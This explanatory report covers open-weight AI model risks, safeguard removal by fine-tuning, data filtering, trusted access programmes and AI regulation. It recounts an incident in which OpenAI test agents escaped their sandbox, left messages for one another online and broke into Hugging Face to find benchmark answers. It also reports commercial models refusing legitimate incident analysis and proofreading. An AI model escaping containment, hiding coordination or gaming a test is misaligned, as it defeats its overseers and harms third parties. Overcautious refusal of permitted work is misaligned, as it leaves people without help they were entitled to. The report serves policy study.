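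Another reply, from Hedlin, is that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, Chinese ones would continue to spread and malicious users could download those instead. This applies the marginal risk argument to a whole country. It works well for an American model that is no more capable than the Chinese models already available to download, but much less well for one that would be the first to give the public some dangerous ability, because attackers would have no comparable model to download until another developer caught up.

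## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

Publishing a model with a new and dangerous ability would be much less risky if its safeguards kept working after people downloaded it. Most of a closed model's safeguards would stop working if its weights were released, because they aren't part of the weights.

The filters that block dangerous requests and answers run on the provider's computers, as does account monitoring. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, but anyone who runs the model can remove it, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

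Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the released weights retain this training. But the training mostly changes a model's responses without removing the underlying information, so fine-tuning can restore the dangerous answers. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it.

Some newer safeguards also depend on the provider. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model to give hazardous answers only when a special marker precedes its reply, and to refuse otherwise. When customers use the model through an API, only the provider's software can write the marker. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can write it themselves, so the method offers little protection once the weights are released.

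For open weights, researchers have therefore put more effort into stopping a model from learning dangerous things at all.

### Leaving material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. Software searched every document for suspicious terms and found too few to flag more than 90% of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A lighter filter, used late in training, kept some that a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

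The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. On biology questions related to weapons, they scored no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, which avoids discarding a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training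 with about 1/30 of the computing. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had worried that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned from its original training. Teaching it the missing subject afterwards could be much cheaper. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the further training that O'Brien and colleagues tried would cost about $50, if the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to use it.

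They also measured the cost directly in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and help biologists design new ones. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins made only 36% as much progress as unfiltered models in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Training the filtered models on the missing sequences then restored almost all the lost performance, for less than $80 even in the largest model.

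Public databases contain most of those sequences. O'Brien and colleagues think good text about biological weapons would be harder to get. They note that a fairly harmless research collection on biology, hacking and chemistry, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere, and it would do little to stop a government with its own experts.

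Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and supplied with each one the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, but the questions were meant to be easy for a layperson with the abstract. The test therefore shows that these models can find an answer in a text, not that they could plan a difficult experiment from many papers or notice what the papers left out.

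The main drawback of filtering is that it also withholds knowledge from people with good reasons to want it. A vaccine researcher, for example, would find the filtered model weakest in her own field. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a different objection, that a government or company could use the same filters to remove historical events or political views.

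### Training a model to resist modification

Other methods are meant to make a finished model's dangerous knowledge hard to recover. Circuit breaking, for example, scrambles the model's internal processing of chosen topics. Some of these methods also include simulated attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them.

O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo existing safeguards. In their own tests, fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles was enough to make circuit breaking ineffective, because the knowledge it was meant to suppress was still in the weights.

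Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering in that it made models bad at using dangerous information even when the prompt contained it. Together, the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

Researchers have since tried building resistance into the first stage of training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered out medical documents, then regularly trained the model to become worse at predicting some of them. A model with about a billion parameters then needed to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was 20-fold at this size and threefold in a model a ninth as large, so it may keep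 growing with model size.

Two million tokens is still a tiny barrier in absolute terms, equal to perhaps 15 to 20 novels, or 0.01% of the model's training data. The measure may slightly exaggerate the recovery, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style. Even so, the method makes an attack harder but doesn't come close to preventing it.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

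In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei named modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. He was referring to work by researchers at Anthropic and the company AE Studio, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026).

Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the software always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. General text mainly trains the core. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes that knowledge. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and offer the complete version to approved laboratories. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version.

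Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It performed about as well as separately filtered models. When half the training data had no labels, it removed knowledge more effectively than filtering, which matters because nobody can label the whole web accurately. Without the relevant modules, it was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtered models were as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because they had learned from the unlabelled documents.

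The separation held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. Roland and colleagues tested whether the knowledge would come back by fine-tuning the models on only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that an attacker with more data or computing power could recover part of it. They also didn't study how training a raw model to be an assistant would affect the separation. The rest of the model can still process text after a module is deleted, so a user could presumably supply the missing facts in a prompt.

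Modular training has to start from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to existing models that divide their work among many small networks, or "experts". They added eight experts to each layer, moved hazardous knowledge into them, then deleted those experts and cleaned up some of what remained. They then tested how much of the knowledge returned after 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training that excluded the life sciences. They compared their method with RMU, a common way to suppress knowledge in a finished model. The table shows scores on a biology test, where guessing gets 25%.

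| Model | Original score | Removable experts, before and after the training | RMU, before and after the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4%, then 42.8% | 44.1%, then 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6%, then 55.0% | 37.4%, then 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6%, then 41.3% | 29.2%, then 60.8% |

The difference is large, but the comparison favours the removable experts. Jin and colleagues put them back for the extra training, so that they could absorb any hazardous knowledge, then took them out again. A developer can do this before release. Someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have those experts, so any knowledge they train into it stays. The result is good evidence that developers can keep improving a model without restoring what they removed, but much weaker evidence that the removal would withstand deliberate attacks after release.

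Removal also erased some useful knowledge. Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of 57 subjects fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the test's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score across the three models.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the knowledge specific to biological weapons fits that description. Hacking depends more on general programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails and testing a guess. A developer who removed everything that teaches those skills would have a poor coding assistant. Defenders need those skills too, because a maintainer usually has to find a flaw before repairing it.

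A model can keep much of its hacking ability even after its developer tries to limit it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

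Moonshot may have missed some hacking material, so a more thorough filter might do better. But general improvements in coding probably explain much of the remaining ability.

When Jin and colleagues removed experts from Qwen3.5, its score on a cybersecurity test fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to guessing, while its broad knowledge score fell by less than two points. These results look more encouraging, but they come from a multiple-choice test of facts about hacking. Moonshot measured whether a model could break into software, and a model can keep much of that skill after losing the facts.

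Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that standard by Moonshot's figures, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test and the best closed models are stronger. The standard also allowed Moonshot to release a model that solved more than twice as many of the test's tasks as its predecessor.

### Releasing a model in stages

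A developer can offer a model through an API first and publish the weights later. In the meantime, it can watch how people misuse the model, improve the model, or decide not to publish the weights. This approach leaves the model's knowledge and useful abilities intact, but the protection it offers ends once someone downloads the weights.

Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before releasing the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI assessed its hacking ability during that time. The way Moonshot hosted the model prevented them from running some of their tests, and their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark, according to TechInformed. Outsiders also can't easily test through an API what a model could do after fine-tuning, which matters more for an open release. A developer can test that privately, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

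Moonshot promised to release K3's weights by 27 July before outsiders had finished testing the model, and it also announced a deadline for K3.1 Pro in advance. A delay before release works as a safeguard only if the developer is willing to miss the deadline when the test results are bad. Özcan and colleagues propose making each step towards openness depend on evidence that the developer can manage the risks. Even a short delay could also reduce the risk of hacking by giving software companies time to fix flaws before everyone has the model.

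### What developers do before they publish

The leading open-weight developers have no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish. Their practices differ widely, and the public evidence for some of them is old.

| Developer and model | What it did before release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then tested it | No trial with human participants |
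| Meta, its most advanced open models of mid-2025 | Had a company safety framework | Published no assessment of the models against it |
| Mistral (as of July 2025) | Published a framework for moderating inputs | Included no further tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 (2026) | Delayed the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability | A delay alone doesn't make a model less capable |
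| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Removed hacking material and measured the effect | Used its own test, and most of the ability remained |
| Reflection AI, Beam (2026) | Compared the model's risks with those of other open-weight models | Its trial with novices had no group without AI |

OpenAI's approach comes closest to testing what an attacker would have, while Reflection AI's test, a comparison with models that are already public, is easier to pass. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

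Data filtering is more common than the table suggests. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the models whose developers used it. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that frontier developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with and without filtering, so outsiders can at least see that the filtering achieved little.

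## Whether open access helps defenders more than attackers

Developers can keep some specialised knowledge out of open-weight models, but so far they have removed little of the models' hacking ability. Security teams also get that ability when a model is released, so a release could still make computer systems safer if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

Nvidia and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter think open access helps defenders more than attackers. They argue that security teams need models "with comparable capabilities" to those that attackers use, and that openness exposes flaws. Many teams can use an open-weight model to look for mistakes in ordinary software, and outside researchers can examine the model itself for weaknesses. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

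Amodei replied for Anthropic that the opposite seemed "at least as likely" to him, especially in biology. Neither side offered any measurements.

### What decides who gains

A defender who finds a flaw in a program has to write a patch and get it onto every computer that runs the program, while an attacker needs only one flaw on one unpatched computer. A model that helps both sides can therefore leave defenders worse off, even if they become much better at their work.

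Suppose a company's systems have n undiscovered flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. Defenders find and repair each flaw in time with probability d, and attackers find each flaw with probability a. If the two searches are independent, the chance that attackers find at least one unrepaired flaw is:

P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ⁿ

The table uses invented numbers for a company with 50 flaws.

| | Flaws defenders repair | Flaws attackers find | Chance of a way in |
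|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new model comes out | 90% | 10% | 39% |
| After, if defenders gain a little | 95% | 30% | 53% |
| After, if defenders gain a lot | 98% | 30% | 26% |

In the second row, defenders miss half as many flaws as before but are more likely to suffer a break-in. They would have to repair about 97% of the flaws to be as safe as they were. The formula is too pessimistic if defenders use the same model as the attackers and use it first, because both would then find many of the same flaws.

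Who gets a capable model first matters a great deal. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to members of Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair flaws before similar models reached attackers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In June the company expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, which suggests a somewhat shorter head start. Even four months is longer than the 90 days that finders usually keep a flaw private, so defenders with early access should be able to publish many repairs in time.

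But a published repair protects only the people who install it. CyberScoop reports that three security organisations concluded in a joint report that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. In July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days, Uren reports. AI tools probably found them, though nobody had confirmed this. Administrators then have to install the repairs on a huge number of machines, and some old equipment never gets an update. Attackers can also learn from a repair where the flaw was.

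An open release gives defenders no head start, because everyone gets the model at once. But it also means that no company can choose which defenders may use the model, and this mattered in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers. The test machines had no outside access except to install software through a service that OpenAI ran.

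Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, but the agents kept trying, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were supposed to be working separately, but they found flaws in the installation service, used it to get onto the internet and left messages there for one another. They then went looking for the answers and broke into Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, did less.

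The attack ran from 9 to 13 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. They still gained wide control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines about a day after first getting in. Software can keep going through thousands of failed attempts, which a human intruder can't, and this increases the attacker's advantage in the formula.

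According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through security alerts detected the intrusion. The security team first tried to analyze the records of the attacker's actions with commercial models, through their APIs. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a company investigating an attack from someone planning one. Forlini later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

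The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the team would normally have expected. None of the stolen credentials in the records left the company. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the attacker in and found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

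Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about it, unaware that its own models were responsible. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its models had obtained. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

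OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, contributed to Hugging Face's technical report and gave Hugging Face access to its less restricted security models. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and getting online in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July hadn't understood what this meant.

### How far the incident supports open models

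The incident is good evidence that a private model without a provider's filters can help people respond to an attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect. Fable wouldn't proofread his article about the incident and passed him to a weaker model.

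The incident gives less support to the claim that defenders need models as capable as the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was much less capable than the models that broke in but was still good enough, presumably because reading the records of an attack is easier than carrying one out. Defenders who want to find flaws before attackers do would have a greater need for a comparable model.

The incident is also weak evidence of what attackers would do with open weights, because the attacker was a closed model with its safeguards reduced. Those safeguards seem to matter, since OpenAI later found that its model could be more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out these protections. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability soon, and Uren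 agrees.

There is already demand for models without safeguards. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers described them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). ThreatDown sells protection against attacks, and most of those downloads may have been harmless. Still, Hugging Face, which itself benefited from an unrestricted model, also distributes thousands of them to anyone who wants one.

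David Sacks concluded from the incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Hugging Face did not go that far. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Doing so is easier for Hugging Face, which has the chips and staff to run GLM-5.2, than for a small business or a local hospital.

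Hugging Face might also have managed with a closed model if it had already had permission to use one with fewer restrictions.

### Trusted access programmes

In a trusted access programme, the developer checks who defenders are and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards on their accounts while still banning clearly malicious uses.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes offering a verified way around their filters when SecureWorld reported a security executive's complaint that no leading provider offered incident responders one. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already giving approved security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards in June, and that Anthropic was planning to expand its own programme. But OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack.

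Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's security | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
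| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | None |

The work Hugging Face needed to do would fall under the lowest tier. But an attack that spreads in a day would be over before a two-day review finished, so a company has to join before it needs help. Members may still face some refusals. Anthropic also normally keeps members' data to check for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines has neither problem.

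OpenAI introduced two tiers of security access in August. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, including incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, while Daybreak Red adds a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of ordinary customers' requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, and to 2% of such requests from Blue members, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue membership therefore makes almost no difference to these requests. But they are mostly about attacking, and the figures don't show how often the model would refuse to read a Blue member's own security records.

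Many defenders can't get full access through Anthropic's programme. It isn't open to people with free accounts, and independent researchers can get only the lowest tier. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, and it can't yet offer them a product that lets them prompt the model themselves. Since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, a Chinese hospital can't rely on the programme.

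Members can also lose access. OpenAI announced that individuals without a hardware-backed passkey, a physical form of login security, would return to the standard restrictions from 1 September (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*). In August five researchers said that OpenAI had cut them off, and the company blamed a technical error (SentiSense, *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*). Such rules and mistakes may be minor, but they could not stop someone from using a model they had already downloaded.

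Companies give the fewest people access to their most capable models. OpenAI planned to limit the advanced hacking features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios points out that selective access also lets the two companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

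Developers have tried to reach more defenders without giving them direct control of a model. Since August, Anthropic has offered business customers code scans by Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. These measures could help many organisations that would never run a large model themselves, but they do less for a company that has an unusual problem or can't send its data off-site.

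In cybersecurity, trusted-access programmes can give defenders the best models months before attackers get anything similar. An older open-weight model is a useful backup for anyone whom the programmes exclude or whose data is too sensitive to send to an outside provider.

### Why biology is different

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its own systems within a week of the attack's start. Because the company runs the service, the fixes protected every user at once. Fixes for other software take longer to spread, but a programmer can often write one in days, and copying it costs almost nothing. Companies can also restore damaged files from a backup.

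Defending people against a new virus is much slower. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute covid-19 vaccines. The first vaccines were ready in under a year, but by mid-2021 most of the world's population had not had a first dose.

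AI may not remove the slowest steps in producing a vaccine. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took up most of the time. A model that designs vaccines faster would help, but it would speed up a step that was already fast. Even if every defender had such a model, people couldn't download a vaccine as they can a software patch.

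A single successful attack also matters far more in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can survive a break-in, and the next attacker has to start again on another company, but a contagious virus spreads by itself and the deaths it causes can't be undone. Even if open models helped a thousand honest laboratories for every person who meant harm, the damage that person did could outweigh the good done by the laboratories.

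Amodei's argument is weaker on how much models help attackers. The best laboratory trial so far found that models gave novices only a small and uncertain benefit, though it used models from 2025. Some defences, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, also work against many pathogens, so governments can prepare them before an attack. But these take years to build too, and a developer deciding whether to publish a model this month has to consider the defences that exist now.

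Trusted access also helps biologists less than it helps security teams. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards unchanged in every tier, so a vaccine researcher whose questions set off the filters would need another arrangement.

A developer can't publish a model's weights for security teams and withhold them from people who want to make biological weapons. But filtering the training data works better for biological weapons than for hacking, so a developer could publish a model that is still useful for security work but has learned little about making dangerous pathogens.

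## How laws treat models whose weights are public

Some developers filter dangerous material out of a model's training data before they publish its weights, but few laws require this, or even require developers to find out what the model can do. Such a law would have to specify which models it covers, whether open models are exempt, and who is responsible after someone else modifies the weights. The European Union has rules on all of this. California and New York require large developers to publish their precautions, while the US government has a voluntary testing programme that reportedly leaves out American open-weight models.

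### Which models a rule covers

Lawmakers usually want to regulate the most capable models and leave the rest alone, but nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until its training ends. Most of these laws therefore use the amount of computing in training as a stand-in. A common estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and T is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

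The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

Efficient models can fall below all of these computing thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and 3% of the American ones. Distillation can also let a developer build a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The European Commission can still designate a model below its threshold as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model has none.

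### What Europe gives open-source models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary. This division is sensible because published weights don't reveal what the developer used for training.

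To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act doesn't require developers to publish the training code, so its standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's.

Guidance that the Commission published in July 2025 denies the exemption to models whose licences allow only research, restrict companies above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama's licence would fail because of its 700-million-user clause, and Kimi K3's probably would too, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. A model under the MIT or Apache licence would pass. Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model, though they can sell optional support.

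In Europe, developers of smaller open models can skip some paperwork, but there is no exemption for very large models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

It is less clear how developers of open-weight models can do that work after release, because they can't see who is using the models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 deals with this by encouraging developers to focus on safeguards before release and to tell users about the risks, according to Özcan and colleagues. They also note that China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights.

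The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 mainly delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The Commission's proposal for those amendments did not change the open-source exemption or the 10²⁵ threshold.

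### Who is responsible for a modified model

If any change to a model made the person who changed it the legal provider, a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records would have to meet a developer's obligations. But if no change did, the original developer would remain legally responsible even after another company had rebuilt the model almost completely.

Under the Commission's guidance, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of the computing that trained it becomes the provider of the modified version, with duties that cover only the modification. For example, a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it would be 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

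| Change to the model | Extra training tokens | Operations | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing its refusals | 10 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00005% | No |
| Adapting it to a hospital's records | 2 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% | No |
| Long further training by another AI company | 8 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

The rule protects the hospital, but it doesn't cover the most dangerous change in the table, removing safeguards, because that takes very little computing. The amount of training measures how much of the model is someone's own work, but it is a poor measure of how much more dangerous they have made it. People who build products on a model can still have separate duties under the Act, and anyone who uses a model to commit a crime is subject to criminal law.

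If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original developer used, and the model doesn't have systemic risk, the guidance sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ instead. In this example, if the developer kept its figure secret, the modifier would become a provider and take on legal duties after about 110 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 trillion if the developer had disclosed the figure.

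In a July letter to the Senate, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, recommended dividing responsibility differently, by giving each company duties that match what it knows and controls. A developer knows how it trained the model, while a company that deploys it knows who the users are. This works well for ordinary business software but is harder to apply to open weights, because the person who removes the safeguards may be anonymous. The developer is then the only company a regulator can find, but it has no control over that person's copy.

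### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

California's SB 1047 would have put more of that responsibility on the original developer than any American law has since. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, submit to outside audits, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster.

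These duties also covered derivatives, including plain copies and most fine-tuned versions. Someone else became responsible only after fine-tuning the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. If a model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, another party could have added almost a quarter as much training without becoming responsible for the result. Before publishing weights, a developer would have had to consider what anyone below that limit might do with them.

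The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics said this would make open release impossible, because developers cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. After amendments, the shutdown duty covered only copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, so the objection no longer applied. The duty of care over derivatives remained the main problem for open-weight developers.

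Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared it would harm open research. OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported the bill. Google and OpenAI mostly sold closed models, so the dispute was not simply between open and closed developers.

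Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, even though a smaller model could be just as dangerous in a sensitive setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
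| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Could the law forbid a release? | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
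| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Neither state exempts open-weight models. Under SB 53, letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the weights. Someone else who fine-tunes the model becomes a frontier developer only if they use more than 10²⁶ operations of their own, and the original developer isn't responsible for everything other people do with the model. Both states ask developers to disclose their precautions but let them decide whether to release a model, which avoided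 the hardest dispute over SB 1047.

### Federal policy before 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In the same order, he asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported that it had found too little evidence to justify restricting the open-weight models then available. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

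NTIA also recommended criteria for identifying powerful models that should be tested before developers published their weights. It treated publication as a particular reason to test a model first, although its report is often remembered as an endorsement of openness.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. President Trump rescinded Biden's earlier executive order later that month, and his administration abandoned the export controls in May. His AI Action Plan, released in July, encouraged open models.

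### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

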